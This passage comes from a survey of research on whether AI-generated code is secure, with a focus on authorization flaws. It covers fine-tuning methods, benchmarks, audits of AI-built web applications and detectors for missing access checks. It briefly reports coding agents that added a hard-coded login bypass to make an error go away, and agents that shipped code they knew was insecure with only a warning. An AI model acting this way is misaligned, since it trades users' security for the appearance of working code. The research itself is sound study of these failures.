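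SafeCoder appeared to succeed on both security and functionality. CodeQL classified 89.0% of the outputs from CodeLlama-7B, an open code model, as secure, and Li and colleagues found that the model's HumanEval score rose from 25.5% to 32.0%.

The recipe is better suited to flaws caused by insecure code than to those caused by missing code. Code vulnerable to SQL injection contains something a model can learn to avoid, such as a database command built by pasting in the user's text. The invoice page from the first section is insecure because a line is missing. Every line it does have would also appear in the correct version, so penalizing the vulnerable code gives the model no particular line to avoid.

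### A thousand outputs from SafeCoder

Tessa and colleagues then measured security and function on the same code. They used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check both whether the program does its job and whether it avoids a particular vulnerability. SafeCoder made 10 attempts at each of 67 tasks. Scaled up to 1,000 attempts, the results were:

| Outcome | Attempts per 1,000 |
|---|---|
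| The model wrote no code | 266 |
| The code did not run correctly | 370 |
| The code ran but was insecure or failed a functional check | 334 |
| The code was secure and working | 30 |

CodeQL rated 648 of the 1,000 outputs secure. Only 30 of the 1,000 passed the tests, so at least 618 of those 648 were broken or vulnerable. At most 364 of the 1,000 ran (the last two rows), so at least 284 of the 648 did not run.

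One of the study's examples shows how this happens. The task was to write a function that reads data from a web request, which in this case stores it in a field called `form`. The generated function treated the request as a dictionary:

```python
data = request.get('data', None)
```

The request object has no `get` method, so the function crashes when the test calls it. The analysers CodeQL and Bandit and the language model GPT-4o all rated the function secure. They were right in a sense, since a function that always crashes cannot leak anything, but it is as useless as a policy that denies every request.

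That function came from PromSec, a third method in the study, which doesn't train the code-writing model but rewrites the prompt repeatedly until an analyser finds no more problems. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's outputs secure, but 60.0% did not run and 13.3% were both secure and working. PromSec's security score from Bandit is a poor guide to security, since it rose from 88% to 98% when the researchers padded the input programs with 200 lines of code that did nothing.

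SafeCoder's 3.0% joint score is strong evidence that researchers had been measuring success badly, but weaker evidence about the effect of the training. Tessa and colleagues did not run CodeLlama without that training on the same tasks, and it might have scored 3% too. They also used SafeCoder's original limit of 256 tokens per answer, which may have cut some longer functions short.

The paper gives a second joint figure for SafeCoder, 10.2%, which supposedly counts only code that passed every analyser and the unit tests. That cannot be right if only 3.0% passed the unit tests, because a joint figure cannot exceed the pass rate for any one of its checks. The figure nearly matches the 10.1% that GPT-4o alone rated secure, so the calculation probably left out the unit tests.

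### Asking the same thing differently

The researchers also changed the comments in the prompts but kept the tasks the same. One change turned instructions into informal questions a student might ask. Another reversed the security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation".

On the methods' original tests, which count only security, the reversed advice lowered SVEN's score by 13 points and SafeCoder's by 8. Informal questions cost them 9 and 3 points. The joint tests showed larger problems:

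| Prompt | SVEN: wrote code (%) | SVEN: secure and working (%) | SafeCoder: wrote code (%) | SafeCoder: secure and working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4 | 5.8 | 73.4 | 3.0 |
| Reversed advice | 63.0 | 1.3 | 77.8 | 2.8 |
| Informal question | 55.5 | 2.1 | 45.7 | 1.3 |

The reversed advice is a slightly unfair test, since a model that disables validation when told to is following instructions. The results on informal questions are more worrying because real developers write that way, and SafeCoder gave no code for more than half of them. The joint scores are too low to compare closely. SafeCoder's fall from 3.0% to 1.3% is about 11 outputs out of 670, which may come from only a few tasks.

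These models are small and old, and current ones handle informal requests far better. But a fine-tuned model still needs testing on prompts worded differently from its training data, especially if developers will type the prompts themselves.

### Synthetic examples

Li and colleagues provide the missing comparison with models that lacked SafeCoder's training. They used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks covering 31 types of weakness, which runs functional and security tests on each output. CodeLlama-7B had a joint score of 8.9% without SafeCoder's training and 7.1% with it. For Mistral-7B, the score was 12.5% without the training and 11.5% with it. So the training did not help on this benchmark and may have done slight harm, even though it improved both the CodeQL ratings and the scores on ordinary programming problems.

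Li and colleagues' own recipe, Secure-Instruct, replaces the scarce real fixes with examples written by larger models. They started from the descriptions of 44 weakness types in MITRE's catalogue and produced two datasets:

1. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,560 deliberately vulnerable snippets. Two static analysers confirmed the flaw in 475 of them. The models then wrote five fixes for each, and the analysers checked that the flaw was gone. After the researchers removed snippets that resembled the test tasks, 856 pairs remained.
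2. In the second, the same two models wrote secure code directly, and the researchers kept 15,600 snippets in which neither analyser found a vulnerability.

The data cost about $224 in total. Li and colleagues used LoRA to train the three larger models and adjusted all the weights of the smallest. The table shows results for the larger dataset. Its first two columns give the share of outputs that CodeQL rated secure on the researchers' own benchmark, and the next two give the joint score on CWEval.

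| Model | CodeQL, untrained (%) | CodeQL, trained (%) | Joint, untrained (%) | Joint, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6 | 69.8 | 8.9 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5 | 66.4 | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8 | 57.0 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4 | 67.5 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

CodeQL's ratings improved by at least 8 points for every model, but the joint score rose substantially for only two. The CodeQL ratings are less trustworthy, partly because CodeQL was also used to filter the training data, so the models had learned from code that passed its checks.

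CodeLlama's gain is still large, and broken code cannot explain it. Better general coding may explain part of it, because the model's HumanEval score rose from 25.5% to 35.6% after the same training. More data did not help much, since CodeLlama reached the same joint score, 22.9%, with the 856 pairs as with the 15,600 snippets. More than three quarters of its answers on CWEval were still insecure, broken or both.

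### Learning to run through the possible flaws

The most convincing of these recipes trains a model to think about security before it writes anything. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, worked with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such models often know how to avoid a vulnerability but don't consider it unless someone asks. The recipe has three steps:

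1. A language model goes through an existing collection of programming exercises and picks out those whose solutions might contain a security flaw. This left 1,327 exercises.
2. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solves each one under a detailed security prompt. The prompt tells it to list the weaknesses that might apply, draft working code, and then check and revise the draft against the list.
3. The student model trains on the teacher's reasoning and code, but the security prompt is left out of the student's input. The student therefore learns to go through the list without being told to.

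Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $100, including the data. The joint score on CWEval rose from 48.2% to 62.2% for QwQ 32B, the strongest of the four models trained.

However, the untrained QwQ scored 60.7% when given the security prompt, so training added 1.5 points over prompting alone. For the other three models, this gain was between 2.5 and 6 points.

The joint score alone undersells the training, though. Wang and colleagues also report what share of the working programs were secure, and dividing the joint score by that share gives the number of working programs. For 1,000 outputs from QwQ, this works out as follows:

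| Version | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 482 | 356 | 162 |
| Untrained, security prompt | 607 | 175 | 218 |
| Trained, ordinary prompt | 622 | 89 | 289 |

The middle column holds the most dangerous outputs, because a developer who tries the program will see it work and may deploy it. The security prompt halved the number of these outputs, and training cut the remainder by about half. However, the trained model wrote more broken programs, which are a nuisance but easier to notice. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much a team relies on functional tests alone. The trained model also got worse at ordinary programming. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, fell from 59.4% to 52.6%. One other model lost a similar amount, and two improved slightly.

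On BaxBench, where a model must write a whole web backend, the security prompt did not improve QwQ's joint score of 18.4%, but security training raised it to 22.0%. The researchers had already given both versions extra training in the benchmark's format.

Two further experiments suggest that SecPI teaches a general habit more than particular fixes. Training QwQ only on injection exercises improved its joint score on memory-safety tasks by about nine points. The student also learned less when the teacher's prompt named the exact weakness in each exercise. Wang and colleagues think this is because the teacher then skipped the search for possible weaknesses, which is what the student needed to learn.

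A habit of this kind could plausibly help with authorization, since checking an invoice page for possible problems might reveal that customers can see each other's invoices. But both halves of the transfer experiment involved code that would be flawed in nearly any application, and neither included authorization.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

The largest direct comparison of fine-tuning and prompting seems to favour fine-tuning. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) had five models complete ten security-sensitive pieces of code in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. Between 40% and 90% of the first attempts contained at least one weakness, depending on the model and language.

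The researchers then tried fine-tuning and three kinds of prompt. They scored each by how far it reduced the total severity of the weaknesses, which they detected mainly with CodeQL. Averaged over the four models that they could fine-tune, the reductions were:

| Method | Reduction in severity (%) |
|---|---|
| Show the model its insecure code and tell it not to repeat it | 22 |
| Give the model a security checklist | 43 |
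| Have the model write its own security instructions first | 59 |
| Fine-tune on secure examples with LoRA | 80 |

The 80% is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on secure completions of the same ten pieces of code they used for testing. They also didn't run any of the code, so a completion that removed the risky feature would have counted as an improvement.

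Its more useful finding is that repairs can introduce new flaws. Fixes often added code to clean or validate the user's input, and that code had weaknesses too. In JavaScript, slightly more samples had weaknesses after models were shown their insecure code than before. The new flaws were usually milder than the old ones. For example, an error message that reveals internal details has a severity of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 9.8 for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server. Replacing the second flaw with the first lowers the total severity, but the program is still insecure.

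Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, avoided both problems by running the code and using tasks the system hadn't trained on. Their system, SecGent, does no fine-tuning:

1. A model imagines an insecure solution to the task, and the system uses it to search MITRE's catalogue for the five most relevant weaknesses.
2. A testing agent writes functional and security tests before any solution exists.
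3. A coding agent, which cannot see the tests, writes the solution with the five weaknesses in its prompt.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent tries a repair. The system keeps the repair only if it improves the functional or the security result without making the other worse.

SecGent reached a joint score of 92.1% on CWEval with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The trained QwQ scored 62.2% on nearly the same tasks, but it is a much older and weaker model, so the gap doesn't measure the value of fine-tuning. Anthropic may also have trained Sonnet on plenty of secure code. Still, a team choosing a system today would do better on this benchmark with a strong general model and good tests than with any of the fine-tuned models above.

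The functional tests matter because security advice can lead a model to write code that is too strict. One task was to store a browser's language preferences in a web header without letting an attacker insert extra lines. An open coding model given only the relevant catalogue entries wrote code that blocked the attack but accepted just one language at a time, so it rejected ordinary browsers that list several. A test of security alone would have missed this error. SecGent's version rejected only the line-break characters that the attack needs.

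### Better coders are not reliably safer ones

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether security comes with general coding skill. If it did, a model specialised in code would be a natural choice for authorization logic. The paper used 307 tasks described only in plain English. Each task has about six functional and six security tests, and a program must pass all of them to count towards the joint score.

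They compared four general models with code-specialised models from the same families, using Python:

| General model | Joint score (%) | Code-specialised model | Joint score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.6 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.0 |
| Mistral Small | 4.7 | Codestral-22B | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | CodeLlama-7B | 2.4 |

The specialised model scored higher in two comparisons and lower in two. The largest difference, 2.2 points, amounts to about seven tasks and could easily be due to chance. These specialised models had extra training in programming, not in security, so the result is not evidence against recipes such as SecPI. It suggests that more training on code in general won't solve the problem.

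GPT-5, the best of the ten main models, wrote working Python programs for 38.6% of tasks and secure ones for 34.5%, but programs that were both for only 14.8%. If the two qualities were independent, it would have written programs that were both for about 13.3% of tasks (38.6% of 34.5%). Its working programs were therefore only slightly more likely to be secure than its programs overall.

The programs were better than these low scores suggest. Of the 15 functional failures the researchers examined, 14 came from mismatches in details that the short English descriptions often didn't specify, such as the format of the answer. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running the newer GPT-5.4, reached 24.3% in Python, and stronger models have come out since. The security failures are harder to excuse. In nine of the ten cases where a program failed to control its input, the program had a check that didn't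 cover the attack.

### What the training and the tests leave out

None of this work deals much with authorization. Li and colleagues note that SafeCoder's 465 pairs include 71 for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page, but only one for incorrect permission assignment, a weakness that typically concerns who can read or change a file. In SecPI's data, the five most common weaknesses are uncontrolled recursion, unsafe file paths, revealing error messages, weak random numbers and excessive memory use. Seven in ten of the exercises are easy, with solutions typically around 650 characters long. Exercises this short seldom involve several users who own different records, so they offer little practice in deciding who may see what.

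Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues included one scenario about missing authentication and none about authorization. The security checklist they give the model covers validating input and keeping private information hidden, but not checking who is making the request. In one failure from the authentication scenario, a Go program completed by Gemini 2.0 Flash has a function that sends visitors to the login page if they haven't logged in. The program never applies that function to the settings page it should protect, so anyone can open the page.

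Another of their examples, written by o4-mini in Java, removes a subscriber from a mailing list. It takes an email address from the request and deletes the matching record:

```java
String sql = "DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = ?";
```

The researchers marked three weaknesses in this code: a password written into the program, unchecked input and an error message that reveals too much. Their list doesn't mention whether the code checks that the address belongs to the person making the request. Nothing in the code shown does this, so anyone could unsubscribe anyone else. That may be acceptable for a newsletter, but it could be a serious object-level authorization flaw for a list that sends medical reminders.

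DUALGAUGE covers 90 weakness types, including the general category of improper authorization. The ten models passed between 87.5% and 92.5% of the tests in that category, depending on the language, among the highest rates in the benchmark. But the pattern of the percentages would fit as few as four tests, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The benchmark also leaves out all four authorization entries in MITRE's Top 25, including missing authorization and the flaw behind the invoice page.

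The benchmark's design makes this omission hard to avoid. Patir and colleagues wanted tests that were fair without information about where the program would run, so they chose attacks that no application should allow, such as reading the server's password file. Reading someone else's invoice doesn't qualify, because some applications allow it.

The same difficulty affects training data. Secure-Instruct can produce examples with little effort because static analysers confirm that the first version of each is vulnerable and the second is not. This step discarded more than two thirds of the vulnerable snippets, and the final pairs covered only 25 of the 44 weakness types. An analyser usually can't confirm that an ownership check is missing. To confirm training pairs for the invoice page, the researchers would first have to write down who may read each invoice, and then run the code as two different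 customers.

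## How often AI-built applications get authorization wrong

Short coding exercises seldom test authorization, so researchers and security companies have begun to examine whole applications written by AI, usually from prompts with little detail about access control. They keep finding authorization flaws but disagree about whether models still leave out simple checks or mostly fail when permissions become complicated.

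### Two hundred live applications

The largest of these studies concerns "vibe-coded" applications, whose creators describe what they want in plain English and leave the programming to an AI agent. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, chose their sample as follows:

1. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Lovable, a platform that builds applications from a chat. This gave 74,800 repositories.
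2. They removed trivial projects, very large ones, tutorials and projects with almost no documentation, which left 38,078.
3. They kept a project only if AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. That left 9,041 applications.
4. Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew 200 of the 984 at random.

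Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, audited each application twice, with different security instructions each time. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 candidate flaws. Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach each one and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed every remaining flaw and confirmed the 1,186 that both judged exploitable, just over half of the original candidates.

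| Category | Confirmed flaws | Applications affected (%) | Critical or high severity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0 | 79 |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0 | 74 |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5 | 71 |
| All ten categories | 1,186 | 91.0 | 66 |

Broken access control was the most common category and also more severe than average. About three quarters of its flaws were in server code. One of the live applications belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large volume of customer information. (OWASP's category is slightly broader than authorization, since its 2025 edition also covers attacks that trick a server into sending requests to internal addresses.)

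The vulnerability count is probably close to complete. Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the reports, and everything they found was already on the list. But the reviewers worked from the code and the live site, so they had to infer the intended access policy. That is easy for patient records but harder for something like a shared planning board. The reviewers also counted only vulnerabilities, so the study doesn't measure how often the applications block users who should have access.

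The 64% is a share of applications, not of authorization decisions, so an application with a hundred correct checks and one missing check counts the same as one with no checks. The figure doesn't show that AI does worse than people, because nobody audited a matching set of human-written applications in the same way. Deng and colleagues also warn against comparing it directly with OWASP's much lower 3.73%.

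### How a check goes missing

Deng and colleagues also studied the commit history behind each flaw. They traced 658 of the 1,186 flaws to what they call hidden security rules, which are requirements of the application that the user did not state in the request. These flaws were most common in access control and injection.

Other flaws arose as the application grew. In one project, the agent wrote a check for an API key (a secret code that identifies the calling program) and applied it correctly to a new group of routes. It didn't go back and add the check to eleven older routes, which stayed open. The researchers attributed 110 flaws to this kind of incomplete change.

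Another 100 flaws came from attempts to get something working. When a login service returned an error, one agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password, which removed the error but also the protection. Most of the flaws in this group involved access control, and 77% were critical or high in severity.

These explanations are partly guesswork, because the researchers could see a user's instructions only when the repository preserved them. They found nine flaws that an instruction had explicitly asked for, and the true number is probably higher.

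### Running the same tasks again

To test whether newer models or better prompts would help, Deng and colleagues restored the projects behind 70 of the flaws to their state before each flaw appeared, then asked an agent for the same feature again. They tried eight settings three times each, changing one thing at a time. The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with a short prompt like one a non-expert might write.

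| Setting | Runs in which the flaw returned (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7 |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5 |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2 |
| Prompt adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0 |
| Agent has an extra set of security instructions | 11.9 |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9 |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8 |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7 |

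These figures cover all kinds of flaw, and the researchers give no separate result for access control. Every task was one on which an agent had already gone wrong, so the figures are also not error rates for ordinary work. Outcomes vary by chance, and in 22% of the combinations of task and setting, three identical runs gave different results. Even the original model might not have repeated its mistake, so the baseline does not show that newer models have fixed three quarters of the problem.

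A few words about production in the prompt cut the rate by more than half without naming any particular flaw, so the models could evidently write more secure code than they did by default. Using the strongest model instead of the mid-range one made no difference. The detailed prompt did worst, and the researchers think it led the agent to follow the specification literally and use less judgement of its own.

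In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. Liu and colleagues found that models can fix many access-control flaws once someone reports them. However, a warning in the code helps only if someone reads it and asks for the fix.

### Three roles and an open registration form

Tests with a fixed prompt remove uncertainty about what the user asked for. *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, producing 75 backends (the server parts of web applications). The prompts included no security advice.

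The authorization task was to build a document-management system with three roles. Administrators can delete documents, editors can update them, and viewers can only read. The prompt included the main access rule but not how people get an account or who assigns the roles.

Automated tools revealed little about authorization in these backends. Static analysers produced 52 valid findings on the 15 role-based backends, nearly half of the total for all five tasks, but more than three quarters of the 52 concerned passwords and other secrets written into the code. The other tool sent thousands of generated requests to each running backend, but it never logged in to a role-based one, so it could not test what a viewer or an editor could do.

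Khan then attacked 30 of the 75 backends by hand, choosing for each task the three with the fewest automated findings and the three with the most. A backend failed if it had any verified security flaw. All six role-based backends failed, compared with 16 of the other 24.

The three backends with the best scan results, all written by GPT-5.2, contained eight of the 14 flaws that Khan found in the role-based task, while the three with the worst results contained six. This is too few backends to prove that a clean scan is a bad sign, but a clean scan clearly doesn't ensure that the authorization logic is correct.

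The most serious flaw was in registration. DeepSeek described a user in one data model and then reused it for new accounts. In simplified form:

```python
class UserBase(BaseModel):
    username: str
    role: UserRole            # viewer, editor or admin

class UserCreate(UserBase):   # what a newcomer may send
    password: str
```

`UserCreate` inherits every field of `UserBase`, including the role, and the server stored whatever role a new user sent. Anyone could therefore register as an administrator and delete every document. Two of the GPT-5.2 backends had the same flaw. Even a correct rule for deleting documents gives no protection in such a system, because the attacker satisfies it. Khan found the failure in a part of the system that the prompt had not specified.

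Khan explains in the thesis that the scanner could not log in to the role-based backends because only an administrator could create accounts. This conflicts with the reported flaw that let anyone register as an administrator, since the scanner could then have had an account too. The printed DeepSeek code creates users without any login check, so the flaw looks real, and Khan's statement that only administrators could create accounts is probably too broad.

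The six failures also don't give a failure rate for the task, because Khan deliberately picked the extremes and some of the flaws had nothing to do with permissions. One GPT-5.2 backend, for example, read each whole request into memory before checking who had sent it, so a stranger could crash it with a 500-megabyte message. But at least three of the six had a severe authorization flaw, which shows that briefly stating the roles does not reliably produce a safe system.

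Other benchmarks run automated attacks on generated backends at a larger scale. One is the whole-backend test that Wang and colleagues used for their fine-tuned models, but their reported scores combine all kinds of flaws and don't include a separate rate for authorization.

### Simple checks and complicated ones

Xint, a company that sells automated security testing, reached a more favourable conclusion about simple checks in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*. Its researchers had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 27 small applications, including URL shorteners from a careful specification and message boards from a casual request for "a simple board". The models consistently added straightforward ownership checks, such as preventing users from editing each other's posts, although the researchers had expected many ownership checks to be missing.

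Gnuboard7 is a large content-management system that AI rewrote from an older product to make it more secure. When it was scanned, authorization flaws were the largest group of findings, at 66 of 238 (28%), compared with 22 of 196 (11%) in the small applications. In a typical case, someone who manages one board can also edit another.

The second kind of rule is harder because it requires more checks. Code can protect a post from other users by comparing the post's author with the caller, but to protect a board from the managers of other boards, it must look up which board the request concerns and then check whether the caller manages that board. Code that checks only whether the caller is a manager lets in managers of other boards, much as the album policy admitted members of any band.

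Xint concludes that fine-grained authorization breaks down as applications grow, but this doesn't follow from its numbers. Both percentages are shares of all findings, so they also depend on how many other flaws each application has. The small applications had 71 findings about overload and missing rate limits, which lowered the share for authorization.

A larger application also has more places where authorization can go wrong. The small applications averaged 0.8 authorization findings each. If a small application has 10 operations that need a permission check, the error rate is about 8%. At that rate, an application with 800 such operations would have about 65 flaws, almost exactly the number Xint found. Xint mentions that large applications have hundreds of endpoints but doesn't report how many checks Gnuboard7 needed. Deng and colleagues found that larger applications had more flaws of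 all kinds in total but fewer per line of code.

| Source | Applications | How the researchers confirmed flaws | Authorization result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 200 live applications, mostly 5,000 to 20,000 lines | Probes of the live site, then two reviewers | Broken access control in 64% |
| Khan | 6 role-based backends, chosen as extremes | Code review and manual attacks | All 6 vulnerable, at least 3 because anyone could become an administrator |
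| Xint, small applications | 27 built from a short request or a specification | Rechecking against the source code | 22 flaws, 11% of findings |
| Xint, Gnuboard7 | 1 large system rewritten by AI | Rechecking against the source code | 66 flaws, 28% of findings |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the applications differed. Xint's small applications came straight from a model, whereas the live ones had often gone through dozens of rounds of changes, which gave agents more chances to overlook an old route or loosen a check. The live applications averaged 1.7 access-control flaws each, about twice as many as Xint's, and were probably much larger. A recent model therefore probably includes the check on an ordinary owner-only page, but an application with many pages probably lacks a check somewhere. Khan's registration flaw is a reason not to rely on a model even for simple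 checks, since the rule about who may become an administrator was uncomplicated but missing from the prompt.

The methods of confirmation also differ in strength. Xint states in one place that its team proved all 434 findings exploitable, but elsewhere that nobody ran them as live attacks. The second statement is more detailed and probably the accurate one, which would make the findings flaws that look real in the code. Even that is stronger evidence than raw scanner output. Khan rejected about a third of the static analysers' alerts, and Invicti's *Security issues in vibe coded web apps analyzed* found that most of the alerts on a large set of generated applications were not real flaws. Duarte and colleagues treat the unreviewed output of their own detector as candidates and base no claim on it.

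Most of the industry research comes from companies that sell security testing and benefit when AI-written code looks dangerous. Xint used its own scanner, and Invicti also sells one. *The State of Security of Vibe Coded Apps*, from the testing company Escape, reports more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities, but that total alone isn't enough to calculate an error rate. Xint's finding that models usually add simple ownership checks is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. Its conclusion about large applications deserves more caution. A Microsoft employee co-wrote the 200-application study, and Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, which competes with the agents whose output the study examined.

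### What an overall pass rate measures

Journalists and security vendors often cite a different measure, the share of coding tasks on which a model writes secure code. The best-known series of these figures comes from Veracode, which sells code-analysis software. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 came first at 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. The average across the more than 100 models tested over the years is 56%. *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025) reported that GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% on the 80 tasks in late 2025, so the best scores haven't risen since then.

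In the test described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment describing it, and Veracode's static analyser then searches the result for known kinds of vulnerability. An analyser usually can't tell that an ownership check is missing, so the invoice page from the first section could easily pass. The 56% figure therefore doesn't show how often models get authorization right, or whether they have improved at it.

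The overall score also depends on the mix of tasks. If four of the 80 tasks concerned authorization and a model failed all four, its score would drop by only five points. A model could also gain 20 points by learning to avoid injection without improving at authorization. A pass rate shows how well a model handles authorization only if the test includes tasks with several users, can detect wrong permissions, and reports those tasks separately.

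How many weaknesses a study finds can depend heavily on its checking tool. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 prompts targeting 12 types of weakness to seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, all now old. CodeQL, a static analyser, found no instance of six of the types, including missing authentication and incorrect permission assignment, and it had no rule for three of those six. The researchers instead asked GPT-4o to look for the six types and told it to rely only on the snippet and its description. That restriction is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but a snippet seldom shows who owns a record.

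### The applicant's identifier

In a case from July 2026, an application had nearly every standard control and still gave a stranger access. Sygnia, a security company, tested a financial firm's system for taking on new customers. The firm's developers had written much of the system with Claude. The firm managed $2 billion in client assets, according to *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data* (Tarre, 2026).

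People often begin such an application, leave, and come back before they have an account or a password. The system had to restore their progress, and it did so roughly like this:

1. When someone starts an application, the system creates a record with a globally unique identifier, or GUID, which is a long code that no other record shares.
2. When the applicant returns, the browser sends the GUID to the server.
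3. The server issues a temporary access token for that application.
4. The browser includes the token in later requests, and the server returns the applicant's data.

The fault is in the third step, where the server treated possession of the GUID as proof that the caller was the applicant. Anyone with another person's GUID could get a valid token and read names, contact and payment details, identity checks and Social Security numbers. The records also covered co-applicants, whose details someone else may have entered.

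The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* describes a design with expiring tokens, request limits, audit logs and detection of suspicious activity. None of these fixes the authorization fault. A token that expires in 15 minutes can still give the wrong person access until then. Request limits make identifiers harder to guess, but they don't stop someone who already has one, perhaps from a forwarded link or a log file. Audit logs only help investigators after the access has happened.

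Even a correct ownership check in the fourth step would not have helped, because the server had issued the token for the requested record and the two would have matched. Strictly speaking, the missing step is authentication, since the server never established who was making the request, but the result is the same as with an object-level flaw.

Sygnia's researchers found the problem by having a language model search parts of the code for misplaced trust. They recommend that developers who ask a model to implement temporary access tokens also specify that identifiers are not secrets and that the server must have independent proof before it issues a token, such as a code sent to the applicant's verified phone or email address. They also recommend testing that one applicant cannot access another's record.

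Sygnia hasn't named the client, and The Next Web points out that nobody can verify the account independently. Sygnia also launched a set of AI security services alongside the findings. The case can't show how common this mistake is, or whether a human developer under the same instructions would have avoided it. But the mechanism is plausible and resembles what Khan found in the registration forms. In both, the later checks could work as designed and still let the attacker through, because the system had already given the attacker the role or token those checks required.

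## Finding errors when no policy is written down

A solver can prove a Cedar policy correct only against a written specification, and most applications have none. The registration forms that Khan attacked and the onboarding system that Sygnia tested both broke rules that nobody had stated. Testing and analysis can still find many errors of this kind, but every method needs a substitute for the missing policy, such as the application's other pages, its database, its menus or a developer's notes. If the substitute contains the same mistake as the code, the method will usually miss it.

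### No crash and no fixed pattern

Automatic bug-finding works best when a bug looks the same in every program. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes, and sanitizers help by turning hidden faults into crashes. One sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, stops a program that reads memory outside its allotted area, which is never correct behaviour. But when a missing authorization check lets a user open someone else's invoice, nothing crashes, because the server returns the same page that the owner would get.

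Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025), in *Anota*, ran a standard Python fuzzer on four deliberately vulnerable applications that together contained 35 flaws in application logic, including access-control flaws. The fuzzer reported none of them, even when the researchers gave it the exact inputs that trigger them, because it could not detect that the attacks it carried out had succeeded.

Static analysers search the code instead, but the invoice page gives them little to find. The comments below mark what an analyser can establish:

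```python
@login_required                             # a login check is present
def get_invoice(invoice_id):                # this value comes from the request
    return Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id).first()   # it reaches a query, but cannot alter the command
```

All of this is also true of the correct version. An analyser could flag the query because it uses an identifier from the request. But as Duarte and colleagues point out, the query is wrong only if nothing elsewhere has already limited callers to their own invoices. A rule that can't detect such a limit has to report every lookup by identifier, and a large application may have hundreds.

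Whether code has a flaw also depends on whether the record it returns is private. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), by the company that makes the Semgrep analyser, compares two functions that each look up a user by number. One returns the person's home address and passport number, and the other returns only a username and email address that are meant to be public. The lookups are identical, but only the first function has an object-level flaw.

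CodeQL and Semgrep have some authorization rules, which look for the standard guards of well-known frameworks. Duarte and colleagues ran both tools on 30 real access-control flaws, and neither found any. Only 66 of Semgrep's 6,398 findings on those applications concerned the right file or route.

These tests used general rules. A developer who knows that every invoice query must filter by account can write a custom rule for this, but that means writing down part of the policy. The analyser will then check every query against the rule.

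### Nine routes out of ten

A detector can sometimes infer the authorization rule from the application's own code. If nine of ten similar routes compare a record's owner with the caller, the tenth is suspect. Duarte and colleagues cite RoleCast and MACE as earlier detectors based on this kind of consistency. FixMeUp, the repair tool described earlier, needed a developer to mark one correct check, but this approach infers the check from what most of the routes do.

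The comparison works only if most of the routes are right. Suppose an application has ten routes that return invoices:

| Routes that check ownership | Routes that should | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | It correctly flags the tenth route |
| 9 | 9, because the tenth serves public sample invoices | It raises a false alarm |
| 2 | 10 | It finds nothing, or flags the two correct routes as unusual |
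| 0 | 10 | It finds nothing |

The last row is a particular worry with generated code. Ten routes written by different developers over several years will probably vary, but one agent writing all ten from the same short prompt may well make the same choice each time. If it leaves the ownership check out of every route, there will be no inconsistency to reveal the error. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

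Some flaws in generated applications are inconsistencies, though. For example, Deng and colleagues found eleven older routes that lacked the API-key check used on the newer ones. Comparing the routes could detect that difference. But if there were fewer than eleven newer routes, the unprotected ones would be the majority, and a simple vote would flag the protected routes instead.

The detector FLINT, described in *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), also infers norms from similar code, but it relies on a norm only if a separate verification step has confirmed it. This should stop it from treating a common mistake as the rule. It still can't infer a norm from similar routes if none of them has the authorization check.

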